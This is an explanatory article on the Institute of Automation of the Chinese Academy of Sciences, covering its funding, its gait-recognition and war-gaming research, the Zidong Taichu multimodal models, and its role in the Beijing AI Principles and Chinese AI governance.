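# The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) and Chinese AI governance

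## The institute and its place in the Chinese state

The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) is a state research institute in Beijing that works on artificial intelligence, robotics and brain modelling. It was founded in October 1956, and CERNET's *Seminar on Automation, Information Held in Beijing* (2001), a report from China's education and research network, called it the country's first automation institute. At that time, automation meant control engineering, the design of systems that regulate machines without a human operator. The institute has since moved into computer vision, speech, language and, more recently, foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Its place in AI governance is odd because it builds these systems and has also employed some of the best-known Chinese writers on AI ethics and safety.

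### Who runs it and who pays

CASIA belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), a state body under China's cabinet that runs more than a hundred research institutes. The president of CAS, Hou Jianguo, is a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the Standing Committee of the national legislature, according to the CAS *Leadership* page. In March 2025 Wang Huning, who chairs the national political advisory body, made a study visit to CASIA with other leaders of that body, and CASIA listed the visit among the headlines on its home page.

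In its 2024 budget, CASIA expected an income of 981 million yuan, roughly 140 million US dollars. Of this, 305 million was a direct grant from the central government and 659 million was "income from professional activities". That category may well include some earnings from customers, but a good part of it is state money. In CASIA's 2023 accounts, it included 78 million yuan from the natural science foundation and 111 million from the key research and development programme, both of which channel government grants. Together they made up 29 per cent of the category that year, so the direct grant alone understates the state's share of CASIA's income.

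The same accounts list total income of 1.26 billion yuan for 2023 and spending of 1.40 billion. According to a note in them, CASIA publishes secret items only as part of a broader heading. The published items for basic and applied research add up to about 688 million yuan less than the totals, a gap equal to nearly half of the institute's spending that year. This gap is presumably the secret part. Secret work is not necessarily military, and the two cannot be separated using these figures. But the member entry for one of CASIA's former laboratories on the website of EtherCAT Technology Group, an industrial association, lists national defence among the laboratory's fields, along with engineering, society and the economy. Some of the institute's research is therefore dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or policing applications, and outsiders can see only part of it.

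The staff figures are older than the financial figures. At the end of 2014 the institute had 574 employees, 535 of them scientific and technical staff, according to its profile on the recruitment site Zhaopin. That total does not include students. CASIA's largest laboratory expected 80 graduate students to finish in 2024 alone.

### From control engineering to multimodal AI

At the institute's 45th anniversary in October 2001, its head, Tan Tieniu, said it had contributed to China's atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and satellite, according to CERNET's *CASIA Celebrates 45th Anniversary* (2001). The Zhaopin profile repeats the claim. Neither account describes what the institute built for these programmes, so the only support for the claim is the institute's own word. It is plausible, though, because bombs and satellites need control engineers and China had few other places to find them.

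The anniversary speech also left out a break in the institute's history. According to the Zhaopin profile, in 1968 the state moved the entire institute into its space technology academy, renamed it and designated it the 502nd research institute of the People's Liberation Army. CAS founded a new Institute of Automation in 1970, the year China launched its first satellite. Strictly speaking, then, today's CASIA dates from 1970, and the people who worked on the satellite during its last two years of development did so elsewhere. CASIA still has a link to space technology through the Chinese Association of Automation, the national professional society, which is based at CASIA and whose president, Yang Mengfei, is a space technology researcher.

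The re-founded institute made its name in pattern recognition, which means getting computers to recognise characters, faces, voices and other regularities in data. Planning for the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition began in 1984 with money from the State Planning Commission, which was funding China's first batch of state key laboratories. The laboratory opened in August 1987. The institute's own history, *State Key Laboratory of Pattern Recognition*, lists the laboratory's main research areas as the theory of pattern recognition, image processing and computer vision, and speech and language processing. Much of what CASIA later became known for, including facial recognition, grew out of these areas. The language work continues under Zong Chengqing, who in January 2025 became president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main international society.

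Brain-inspired AI, whose design borrows from the structure or workings of the brain, came next. CASIA's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab presents it as a long-term programme of the whole institute and as the last step on a path from automation through information technology to "Intelligence Science". Some of the work is plain neuroscience. CASIA's Brainnetome Atlas, for instance, divides the brain into regions by their connections, and in January 2025 the institute released a version for chimpanzees. In the same month the science ministry approved a new State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology (2026). Another CAS centre hosts the laboratory, and CASIA contributes staff and expertise.

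CASIA began work on foundation models in 2020 and a year later produced Zidong Taichu, a multimodal model, which handles several kinds of data such as text, images and sound. It then reorganised around multimodal AI. In 2023 it merged its two state key laboratories, one for pattern recognition and one for the management and control of complex systems, into the State Key Laboratory of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Systems. In its first year the merged laboratory worked on more than 700 projects, over 300 of them national, with contracts worth about 400 million yuan in total. The central budget lines that carry the laboratory's name came to only nine million yuan in 2024. The title of state key laboratory mostly brings standing in the competition for state projects.

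Qiao Hong, a roboticist, directs the laboratory and is a member of the national political advisory body, according to Shenzhen University's *Hong Qiao*. The laboratory's older name is still in use. A June 2026 *Global Times* report on robots with a "smart brain" said a team led by CASIA's pattern recognition laboratory had won an international contest for world models, which let a robot simulate the result of a movement before making it (Li Xundian, 2026). The contest drew 526 teams from 27 countries.

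### How a CAS institute works

A CAS institute is a separate legal entity with its own budget, staff and laboratories, but CAS decides much of what it works on. According to a *China Science Daily* (2026) report on the release of the academy's plan for 2026 to 2030, CAS wants its people to think of themselves as a national team, and it judges topics, projects and results by whether they express the will of the state and meet its needs. AI is one of the plan's priority fields. CAS also intends to form consortia and large task forces across institutes, which would give each institute's director somewhat less say over who works on what.

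CASIA's state missions vary in size. Its 2024 budget includes 13 million yuan for measuring sugar cane plants from the air and the ground, to help breeders. Another budget line funds both a canteen renovation and a project in which the institute tracks press coverage of CAS to assess the academy's public image.

CASIA's second job is teaching. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), which CAS runs directly, dates from 1978. Its students do their research inside the academy's institutes, which numbered more than a hundred according to the university's report for 2013. CASIA admits its own doctoral students every year and led the creation of what it calls China's first school of artificial intelligence. This gives the laboratories a steady supply of young researchers, and it means that many of the people in China's AI industry studied at places like CASIA.

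CASIA also brings its research to market through companies. The state pays for basic research in a laboratory, researchers turn a result into a product, a company sells it, and the institute keeps a stake. In 1984 CASIA founded the China Automation Technology and Engineering Group, one of the country's first high-tech enterprises. The group developed a handwriting recognition system that, according to CERNET, had 60 per cent of the domestic market by 2001. The best-known name in Chinese handwriting recognition is Hanwang. Around 2015, the Zhaopin profile listed it first among more than ten technology companies in which the institute held shares. CERNET credited the system to the group, so the 60 per cent cannot be taken as Hanwang's own market share.

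That route is still open. Wang Jinqiao, CASIA's deputy chief engineer, also chairs the company that sells Zidong Taichu technology, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026) describes. The gait-recognition firm Watrix also came out of the institute. But CAS has become more selective. Over the past five years it has closed or shed what it calls bad companies and told its institutes to slim down and stick to their main work, while still pressing them to get patents into use. Institute directors therefore have reason to want spin-offs that serve a national priority, but to be wary of any that only make money.

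CASIA houses LIAMA, a Sino-French laboratory for computer science, automation and applied mathematics. It also publishes three journals: *Acta Automatica Sinica*, the *IEEE/CAA Journal of Automatica Sinica* and *Machine Intelligence Research*.

### Tan Tieniu, Xu Bo and Wang Feiyue

Tan Tieniu's career shows that work at the institute can lead to senior posts in the state. Tan earned a doctorate at Imperial College London in 1989, worked at the University of Reading and returned to China to research biometrics, the identification of people by physical traits such as face, iris or walk. After directing both the pattern recognition laboratory and CASIA, he became a vice president of CAS and then deputy head of the central government's liaison office in Hong Kong. Nanjing University's *Tan Tieniu* lists his present post as chair of the university's Party council. In 2018 he lectured on the development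 of AI and its effects on society to the Standing Committee of the national legislature, whose members might regulate the technology.

Xu Bo, a specialist in speech recognition, was director when CASIA launched Zidong Taichu in 2021. Xu argued that models that learn from text, images and sound together could lead from narrow AI, which does one task, towards general AI. This was both a slogan and a research bet, since it combined the institute's older strengths in vision and speech with the new large models.

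Wang Feiyue works on parallel intelligence, a method that pairs a complex real system, such as a city's traffic or a chemical plant, with an artificial counterpart in software. Engineers use the artificial system to run experiments that would be too slow, costly or dangerous in reality. The two systems then run side by side, and engineers use data from the real system to correct the artificial one, whose results guide control of the real system. CASIA has applied the approach in petrochemical plants. Wang is also chief supervisor of the Chinese Association of Automation, according to its newsletter (Chinese Association of Automation, 2026). In October 2026 he was still speaking as a CASIA researcher at the association's congress, where his topic was the path of AI and the automation of knowledge work (Shen Chunlei, 2026, *2026 China Automation Congress Held in Beijing*).

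### Builder, adviser, employer

The Chinese Academy of Sciences does not stand behind every model, policy proposal and warning about AI in the same way, although news reports often use its name as if it did. The difference matters a good deal in CASIA's case.

CASIA counts as a builder of AI when one of its laboratories develops a system under contract or with state funds. The institute as a whole is responsible for that work because it chose or accepted the project and handled the money.

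CASIA advises the government when officials draw on its expertise. Its 2024 budget lists advisory reports to government, alongside papers and graduate students, among the outputs of a 19-million-yuan programme for supporting research talent. The new CAS plan calls for the academy to do more as a national think tank. Such advice can shape policy but is not binding, and officials rarely disclose which parts they used. Membership of a political advisory body, such as Qiao Hong's, gives a researcher access but no vote on laws.

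CASIA also employs scholars who speak for themselves. The AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Team* page lists Zeng Yi, CASIA's most prominent voice on AI safety, as director. It gives CASIA as his affiliation and that of several research fellows, while the collaborating fellows come from Cambridge, Munich and Pretoria. These affiliations only identify employers. Zeng was at CASIA when he signed a statement on the dangers of advanced AI, but his signature did not commit CASIA to it, just as the Cambridge fellow's views do not commit Cambridge. A Chinese state institute has more ways than a British university to discourage its staff from speaking, so CASIA's silence may signal some tolerance of what Zeng said. But that tolerance does not amount to a policy or oblige CASIA's engineers to build their systems differently.

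## Face and gait recognition, war games and the Zidong Taichu models

CASIA's data sets for identifying people are more widely used than its products. Researchers in many countries have trained face recognition systems on photographs CASIA collected, and they compare gait recognition systems, which identify people by how they walk, on videos CASIA filmed. Both collections came from the biometrics work that Tan Tieniu helped establish at the institute.

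### How a walk becomes a match

A gait recognition system starts with ordinary video. Software finds each walker, tracks them from frame to frame and separates them from the background, then colours the walker white and everything else black. The resulting silhouette shows the outline of the body but not the face, the skin or the pattern of the clothes. The software scales every silhouette to the same height so that distance from the camera matters less.

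Next, a neural network takes a few dozen silhouettes, enough to cover a full stride, and turns them into a feature vector, a long list of numbers describing the walk. Engineers train the network on several walks by each person, adjusting it until each walk's vector is closer to those of the same person's other walks than to those of anyone else's. To identify a new walker, the system computes a vector from the new video, measures its distance from every vector in a stored gallery and returns the nearest.

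Researchers usually report how often the nearest vector belongs to the right person, a score that applies only when that person is in the gallery. Most people on a street are not on any police list, so the system also has to return "no match" almost every time. If 100,000 people walk past the cameras in a day and the system wrongly matches one in a hundred of them, the police get a thousand false alarms that day, even if the system never misses a real suspect.

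CASIA-B, the institute's best-known gait dataset, dates from 2006 and contains 13,640 video sequences of 124 people. Eleven cameras at different angles filmed each person walking six times normally, twice with a bag and twice in a coat. The participants knew they were being filmed, but probably few expected researchers to be using the videos twenty years later. *Gait Recognition in the Wild* (2021) still counted CASIA-B among the two most popular datasets in the field.

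In 2014 a CASIA team released CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of 494,414 images of 10,575 people, most of them actors. The team gathered the photographs automatically from the film site IMDb without asking the actors. This was common practice at the time, and public photographs of celebrities are about the mildest case of it, but the dataset also helped make it normal to treat any face on the web as training material.

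### Watrix and the surveillance debate

Huang Yongzhen, a former CAS researcher, left academia in 2016 and co-founded Watrix to sell gait recognition. He told the South China Morning Post, in *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix*, that the research had developed under CAS but was originally inspired by a study by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Police in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing had already run trials, and Watrix was helping them track suspects from robbery scenes. The second version of its software could analyse live camera feeds across a very large city. The company was also talking to security firms from five other countries, including India, Russia and the Netherlands.

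Huang put the software's accuracy at over 96 per cent "at the laboratory level", while ITPro's *Chinese cities roll out gait-recognition technology, alarming human rights campaigners* gives 94 per cent. Neither article gives the size of the gallery or the rate of false alarms, and without those the figures are little guide to how well the software would work on a street. Academic researchers also doubted the laboratory results: *RealGait* (2022) objected that conditions in existing gait datasets, including CASIA-B, differ greatly from those in real use. *Gait Recognition in the Wild* stated in 2021, well after Watrix's police trials, that the technique was not yet in wide use. The trials may have led to few permanent systems, or academics may not have known what the police were running, and the published evidence doesn't settle which.

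Huang said that facial recognition needs people to look into a camera, whereas with gait "cooperation is not needed". Watrix and its critics agree that this sets gait recognition apart. Watrix treats it as the selling point, because fugitives avoid cameras. Human rights campaigners object that people who cover their faces can still be identified from 50 metres away and have no practical way to opt out. The range of targets also quickly widened to include offences much less serious than robbery. ITPro reported that Beijing and Shanghai had used the technology to spot jaywalkers.

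Huang replied that the technology benefits society and that Watrix gives the police one more tool for solving cases. He added that it could alert nursing home staff to a fall and help hospitals diagnose neural disorders. These uses are real enough, but the police can't ask everyone who passes a street camera for permission, as a nursing home can with its residents. The Beijing AI Principles, which CASIA co-issued in 2019, call for respect for privacy. China's 2021 law on personal information classes biometric data as sensitive, but it also allows identification equipment in public places where public security requires it, which is the use in dispute.

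CASIA's researchers also work on detecting manipulated media, from a 2013 test set of doctored photographs to more recent detectors for deepfakes.

### War games

The institute's game-playing programs raise the dual-use question more directly. Some play civilian games, while others command simulated armies. AlphaHoldem, which a CASIA team presented in 2022, learned two-player poker by playing against versions of itself. In 2017, a program called CASIA-Prophet beat human teams seven games to one in a war-gaming contest sponsored by the China Institute of Command and Control, a professional society whose field includes military command systems.

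CASIA later opened Miaosuan, an online platform where people and programs fight simulated ground battles and outside researchers can enter their own programs. The name comes from *The Art of War*, where it refers to the calculations a commander makes before a battle. In a typical game, each side moves tanks, infantry vehicles and foot soldiers across a map of hexagons, sees only the enemy units within its line of sight, and scores by holding objectives and destroying units. The game is harder for a program than Go because much of the board is hidden and many pieces move in each turn.

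In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, connected the 2017 contest to the Chinese military's wider interest in using AI for war-gaming and eventually for command decisions. The subject of the games and the sponsor of the contest are documented, and one of CASIA's former laboratories listed national defence among its fields. It is an inference that military units train against CASIA's agents or take advice from them. The inference is reasonable for training, where a tireless opponent is useful even if it is imperfect. It is much weaker for real command, because a war game has fixed rules and known weapon strengths, and an agent that has learned to exploit those could fail badly without them. Zeng Yi, then at CASIA, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that humans must keep control of all AI-enabled weapons.

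The US Commerce Department's Entity List limits exports of American technology to the organisations it names. The department added CAS's Institute of Computing Technology in December 2022 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institution, in March 2025. It did not add CASIA on either occasion, and the listing of one CAS institute does not extend to the others.

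### The first Zidong Taichu

In July 2021, the month Zidong Taichu was launched, Liu, Zhu and colleagues described its design in *OPT* (short for Omni-Perception Pre-Trainer). The team, which included Wang Jinqiao, presented the model as the first pre-trained model to connect text, images and sound.

The model has three encoders, which turn raw inputs into vectors. The text encoder splits a caption into words and fragments of words. The image encoder uses an existing object detector to pick out 10 to 100 regions of a picture, and records where each region lies. The audio encoder uses wav2vec 2.0, an existing speech model, to cut a recording into short pieces. OPT then joins the three sequences end to end and feeds them into a cross-modal encoder. This encoder is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It lets each word, region and piece of sound influence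 how all the others are represented.

One decoder turns the result into text. The other uses it to predict an 8 by 8 grid of image codes, which another network converts into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, about the size of an icon.

The training consists mostly of hiding things and making the model guess them. At the finest level, the team hid 15 per cent of the words and trained the model to recover them from everything else. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

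−log P(hidden words | visible words, image, audio),

averaged over the data. It is near zero when the model gives the right words a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The image and audio versions work in a similar way, except that there the model has to reproduce the numerical features of a hidden region or sound, or pick out the right ones.

The team also hid the text, image or audio entirely, each with a probability of 0.3 but never all three at once, and the model had to rebuild the caption and the picture from what remained. As a result, the finished model can work from a photograph alone or from speech alone. In the last exercise, the team swapped in a caption, picture or recording from another example, and the model had to tell which of the three still belonged together. This exercise mattered most. The full model scored 58.1 out of 100 on an image-labelling test,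 compared with 50.7 without the matching exercise.

OPT's speech results are weaker than they look. OPT got about 31 per cent of words wrong on 5,000 test recordings, against 48 per cent for Baidu's commercial service and 57 per cent for IBM's. But the recordings came from Open Images, the same collection as OPT's training data, and people describing its images tend to repeat phrases such as "in this image I can see". OPT was trained on hundreds of thousands of these descriptions, whereas the commercial services were built for general speech.

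### The 100 billion parameters

Nearly every announcement of Zidong Taichu calls it the world's first multimodal model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. OPT does not support that figure. Liu and colleagues gave no total, but their cross-modal encoder is the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. Even with the decoders and borrowed encoders, the whole system would probably have fewer than a billion. The team trained it on 641,716 images with captions and speech, using four graphics processors.

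CASIA may well have built a much larger version alongside the one in the paper, but published accounts of its size vary. *From Perception to Cognition*, published by Huawei's AI software project MindSpore, gives the 2021 model "hundreds of billions" of parameters and the version opened to developers in 2023 3.8 billion. KrASIA, a business news site, wrote that the model "ostensibly" had tens of billions. Some of the variation comes from translation, since the Chinese term for a hundred billion can also mean hundreds of billions. But *Haidian's Full-Stack Domestic AI*, a profile by the Haidian Federation of Industry and Commerce (2026), says the original proposal to CAS was for a 100-billion-parameter model and, a few paragraphs later, quotes Wang saying the team had applied for a trillion. The 100 billion figure is best read as the name of a funded project until someone documents a model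 of that size.

The hardware has a similar gap. CASIA and its partners present Zidong Taichu as Chinese from the chips upwards, but the four processors in the paper were V100s, made by the American company Nvidia. The large model ran on Huawei's Ascend 910A chips, and Wang gives a believable account of that work in the Haidian profile. Chips overheated or dropped out during training, storage connections failed, and Huawei's MindSpore software had so few users that the team often could not tell whether a line of code had run correctly. The team saved the model every two hours, and someone had to watch the servers. The federation attributes the choice of Huawei's chips to limited supplies of Nvidia's A100. State policy seems the likelier reason, because Washington did not restrict the A100 until 2022, a year after the launch, and a domestic stack was already part of the CAS project.

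### From 2.0 to 5.0

Xu Bo unveiled version 2.0 in Shanghai on 16 June 2023, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023). The new version added video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds, which record shapes as measured points in space. Xu explained in MindSpore's *Zidong Taichu 2.0* that factories had asked for this because they need to process temperature, humidity, pressure and liquid levels. Version 2.0 again ran on Ascend hardware, with computing power from a centre in Wuhan. CASIA's examples of its use included a neurosurgery robot that combines sight and touch during an operation, help with diagnosing rare diseases at a Beijing hospital, and reading photographs of traffic violations.

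Version 3.0 followed in Wuhan on 26 November 2024 (China Daily, *'Zidong Taichu' multimodal model 3.0 launched at OVC*, 2024). It focused on reasoning across different kinds of data. Version 4.0, released in 2025, can enlarge, rotate and move an image while it works on a question. Wang told *Hubei Daily* (2025) that it could answer questions about a three-hour video within seconds and reasoned at about the level of a university student. In one demonstration it was shown a snooker table and estimated how many more shots a player needed to win. Wang also called its reasoning with images world-leading, but the newspaper printed no test scores.

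In September 2025 a separate CASIA team released SpikingBrain, a brain-inspired large language model whose units fire in sparse pulses, somewhat like neurons. The team trained it on chips from the Chinese company MetaX.

The latest Zidong Taichu model, ZDTaichu5.0-9B, is also the easiest to check because its weights are public. The company behind the models released them on 15 September 2026, according to Yicai's *Zidong Taichu Open-Sources ZDTaichu5.0-9B* (2026). The model has about nine billion parameters and is meant for robots and other machines that must understand physical space. By the company's own count, it came first among models under ten billion parameters on eight of nine tests of spatial understanding. This is a respectable niche, but Zidong Taichu no longer competes with models the size of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters and was released in July 2025 by Moonshot,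 one of China's leading private developers.

Wang more or less accepts this. In NetEase's *Interview with Zidong Taichu Chairman Wang Jinqiao* (2026), he argued that no model can be good at everything, because the best data in many fields stay in a few people's hands. In this account, the big Chinese developers use much the same architecture and differ mainly in their mix of training data. Zhipu and Moonshot focus on coding and long documents, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao on general knowledge in Chinese, and MiniMax and Tencent's Hunyuan on multimodal work. MiniMax and Hunyuan are therefore Zidong Taichu's nearest rivals, and both are far better funded.

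### Selling it

Three organisations share the work: CASIA's own centre does the theory, Wuhan AI Research does the engineering, and a company registered in early 2024 sells the products. Wang has a leading post in all three, which must make it easier to get research results to customers. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell which organisation Wang is speaking for when praising the model. Two local governments have helped. Beijing's Haidian district gave the company free temporary offices, and Zidong Taichu's national operations headquarters opened in Wuhan in March 2025.

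*Hubei Daily* reported more than a thousand partner companies and 60 applications. A medical distributor, for instance, cut the time for a stocktake of implants and instruments from three days to four hours, and a manufacturer uses the model to guide robots that weld car bodies. The company's general manager hoped for revenue of about 100 million yuan (roughly 14 million US dollars) in 2025. That would equal a tenth of CASIA's expected income for 2024 and about a third of Zhipu's revenue that year.

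Wuhan AI Research is now focusing on robots and science. It is setting up five training sites where robot makers can teach their machines industrial tasks. A lack of data is the main constraint. Wang told the interviewer that an operator steering a robot arm by remote control can record only 30 to 50 simple actions an hour, while a person holding a sensor-equipped gripper can record 300 or 400. In spring 2026, the company launched ScienceClaw, a scientific agent platform that reads papers, proposes experiments and tests them in simulation.

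ScienceClaw got most of its publicity from football. For the 2026 World Cup, the company modelled the coaches and each of the 22 players on the pitch as separate agents, and used rewards and penalties for attack, defence and fouls to simulate the match. A war game is much the same kind of problem, with two teams of agents that have opposed goals and incomplete information. Nothing suggests that the football work has a military purpose, but the skills would transfer easily to military work, and export controls or ethics rules based only on a product's stated use would not cover that possibility.

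### A regulated institute

Zidong Taichu also made CASIA subject to AI regulation. Seven government bodies, including the ministries for science and for public security, issued China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. According to Han Kun Law Offices (2023), Article 17 requires any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

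On 31 August, Yicai reported the first eight models approved for public release, including Zidong Taichu and models from Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime. Nearly 80 Chinese models with over a billion parameters existed by then, so CASIA's model was approved ahead of most. Its early approval may reflect good preparation, official trust in a state institute, or a wish to include one on the first list. State ownership did not exempt CASIA from the approval process.

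Approval mattered less to CASIA than to the companies. Baidu opened its chatbot to everyone at once, while CAS had not yet introduced its service, according to a person quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2023). CASIA could also do most of its work without permission. The rules were written for chatbots and what they might tell people, and most of the systems CASIA builds are not chatbots. Article 2 exempts research institutes, companies and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A model that stays in the laboratory or guides a welding robot in a factory therefore falls outside the rules, however capable it is.

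## The Beijing AI Principles and the institute's part in rule-making

China's rules on generative AI don't cover most of what CASIA builds. Ethical principles nominally cover far more of it. Zeng Yi led the drafting of one of China's best-known sets of these principles while he was at CASIA.

### The fifteen principles

The Beijing AI Principles were released on 25 May 2019, and accounts differ on CASIA's role. China Services Info described a joint release by BAAI, Peking University, Tsinghua University, CASIA, another CAS institute and an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. According to *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a page from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directed at CASIA, BAAI led the release and the others endorsed the text that day. The same page names Zeng as lead drafter, while Xinhua's *Beijing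 publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) introduced him as "BAAI director". These accounts show only that CASIA signed the principles and employed the person who led the drafting.

Seven of the principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Developers should do good, serve humanity, answer for the effects of their products, control risks, design ethically, include people whom AI might otherwise neglect, and share their platforms. Controlling risks means continuously working to make systems robust, reliable and controllable, and this work extends from the data to a system's surroundings. Privacy gets less space, appearing in a sentence that says developers should "sufficiently" respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. The word "sufficiently" is loose enough to allow police use of gait recognition.

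The principles on use concern competence, consent and training. People affected by a system should understand what it does to their rights and interests, and they should have a way to withdraw their data or leave the service if something unexpected happens.

In the governance section, the clause on harmony calls for cooperation between disciplines, organisations and countries, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race". Another clause recommends caution with applications that could have huge effects on employment. The clause on long-term planning encourages research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability.

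### The national principles

On 17 June 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published eight national principles for AI. TechNode (2019) listed them as friendliness to people, fairness, inclusiveness, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and governance that adapts as the technology changes. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the committee, and Zeng was a member.

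The two texts are most alike in their final clauses. The Beijing AI Principles call for strategic planning so that AI continues to benefit both "society and nature". The national committee called for research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI", so that it "always moves in a direction that is beneficial to society" (translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, 2019). The committee's clause leaves out the Beijing clause's references to AGI, superintelligence and nature.

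If someone carried the idea from one text to the other, it was most likely Zeng. In an interview about the national principles with Liu (2019) of the state broadcaster CGTN, he talked about "strategic research to predict the future". But the two texts are only 23 days apart, and the national committee presumably had a draft before May. The wording could have originated in either text, or Zeng could have argued for the same thing in both places.

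The rest of the overlap is weaker evidence. The national text gives privacy its own heading but not employment. Its English version, posted by the CAS Institute of Automation (2019), puts cooperation across disciplines and borders under openness instead of harmony. Fairness, privacy and safety appeared in nearly every such document of the time, including the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted three days before the Beijing principles.

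### Whether they bind anyone

Neither the Beijing principles nor the national principles contain penalties or give anyone the power to inspect. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the national principles as "aspirational". A TechNode comment piece (2019) called the Beijing principles "bland and unsurprising" on the surface but said they moved the global discussion forward.

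Defenders can reply that later binding rules addressed some of the same issues. China's 2021 law on personal information lets people withdraw consent, and its rules on recommendation algorithms, issued the same year, let users switch off personalised suggestions. Both provisions resemble the Beijing clause on consent. Rules issued in 2022 require conspicuous labels on deepfakes.

Some of the ideas became law, but it is much harder to show that lawmakers took them from the Beijing principles. European law already gave people the right to withdraw consent in 2018. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, attribute the early Chinese rules largely to "content security", the Party's wish to keep generated material from undermining its control of information. That aim is not in the fifteen principles.

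In 2023 the science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and eight other bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*. Institutions whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee. Some projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems used where people could get hurt, also need a review by outside experts. Unlike the rules on generative AI, the measures cover laboratory research, so they can apply to CASIA systems that the public never uses. Their weakness is that an institution's own committee usually does the first review. A pilot of ethics review for AI followed in 2026.

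The clause on AGI and superintelligence has had the least legal effect. In 2021 the national committee published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times, but those were not binding either. In early 2026 two groups of legal scholars addressed extreme risks in their proposals for a general AI law, but it was unclear then whether the state would ever pass one.

### Committees and standards

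Zeng's seats on official bodies are CASIA's most direct known link to rule-making. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list from his research group, shows him as a member of the national governance committee from 2019. That committee advises the science ministry and publishes principles and norms, but it cannot license products or fine companies.

Zeng joined the AI ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee in 2020. The subcommittee issues guidance and leaves institutions to approve individual projects. In February 2024 it published guidelines for research on brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a machine. Zeng works on brain-inspired AI and may well have contributed, but his membership doesn't prove that he did, or that CASIA shaped the 2023 review measures or the 2026 pilot.

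Since 2021 Zeng has also chaired the CAS ethics committee for information technology and AI. This post could matter more to CASIA's engineers than either of his national seats, because CAS runs the institute and can set conditions on its work.

China's main body for AI safety standards is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity. Most of its standards are formally voluntary, but its requirements for generative AI guide the security assessment that a public chatbot must pass. Its AI Safety Governance Framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. In March 2026, TC260 set up an AI safety working group. The newsletter names Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory as its chair and officials from two cybersecurity bodies, a police research institute and a think tank under the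 industry ministry as vice-chairs. None of them is from CASIA, though its engineers may be among the ordinary members, who do much of the drafting.

Zeng holds all the named seats personally. By July 2026 he was appearing at events as a professor at Renmin University of China. If he has left CASIA, the institute has no evident claim to keep the seats.

Zeng's group has also produced Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP), an online collection in which readers can compare principles from governments, companies and other organisations by topic. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* applies the Beijing approach to children, and includes training for them and their parents to prevent "blind faith" in AI. The AI4SDGs network, which Zeng has chaired since 2020, promotes the use of AI for the UN's Sustainable Development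 Goals.

### Scoring countries

The group's most ambitious policy project is the AGILE Index, which ranks countries on AI governance. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covered 40 countries, up from 14 the year before. CASIA's ethics centre published it with three other organisations, including Beijing-AISI, and Zeng headed all four. A national science programme and Beijing's science commission funded it.

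The index has four pillars: a country's level of AI development, its governance environment, its governance instruments and their effectiveness. Below them are 17 dimensions and 43 indicators, scored from 0 to 100. For things that can be counted, such as papers or data centres, the basic formula is

score = 25 × (x − mean) / s + 50,

where x is the country's figure and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries differ. An average country gets 50, and one that is two standard deviations above average gets 100, the maximum. Legal indicators follow fixed rules. A general AI law in force earns 100, a law that is drafted or passed but not yet in force earns 50, and anything less earns nothing.

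The team sets no explicit weights. It averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars and pillars into a total, so the weights depend on how many items are averaged at each step. For example, South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 but planned to apply it only from January 2026, so it scored 50 on one of the three legislation indicators. Legislation is one of seven dimensions in its pillar, and there are four pillars, so the law added 50 / (3 × 7 × 4), or about 0.6 points, to South Korea's total out of 100. Bringing it into force would add another 0.6.

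Recorded AI incidents carry an eighth of the total weight, about ten times as much as a general AI law, because they are the only indicator in one of the environment pillar's two dimensions. The team takes the incidents from public databases that rely heavily on news reports, so a country whose press reports freely on AI harms may look riskier than one whose press does not.

The development pillar causes a bigger problem. High-income countries average 48, 71, 58 and 43 on the four pillars, or 55 overall. The other countries average 24, 72, 38 and 46, or 45 overall. Six points of that ten-point gap come simply from having more AI. The index's stated idea is that governance should match development, much as in one of the Beijing principles, but a country with little AI and few AI laws fits that idea quite well and still scores badly.

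China ranked first in 2025 and the United States fell to second. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to looser policy on AI legislation, including the repeal of a 2023 executive order. But a drop from 100 to 50 on the general-law indicator lowers the total score by only 0.6 points. Either the two countries' scores were almost level, or something else also affected their rankings, perhaps the addition of 26 countries to the comparison.

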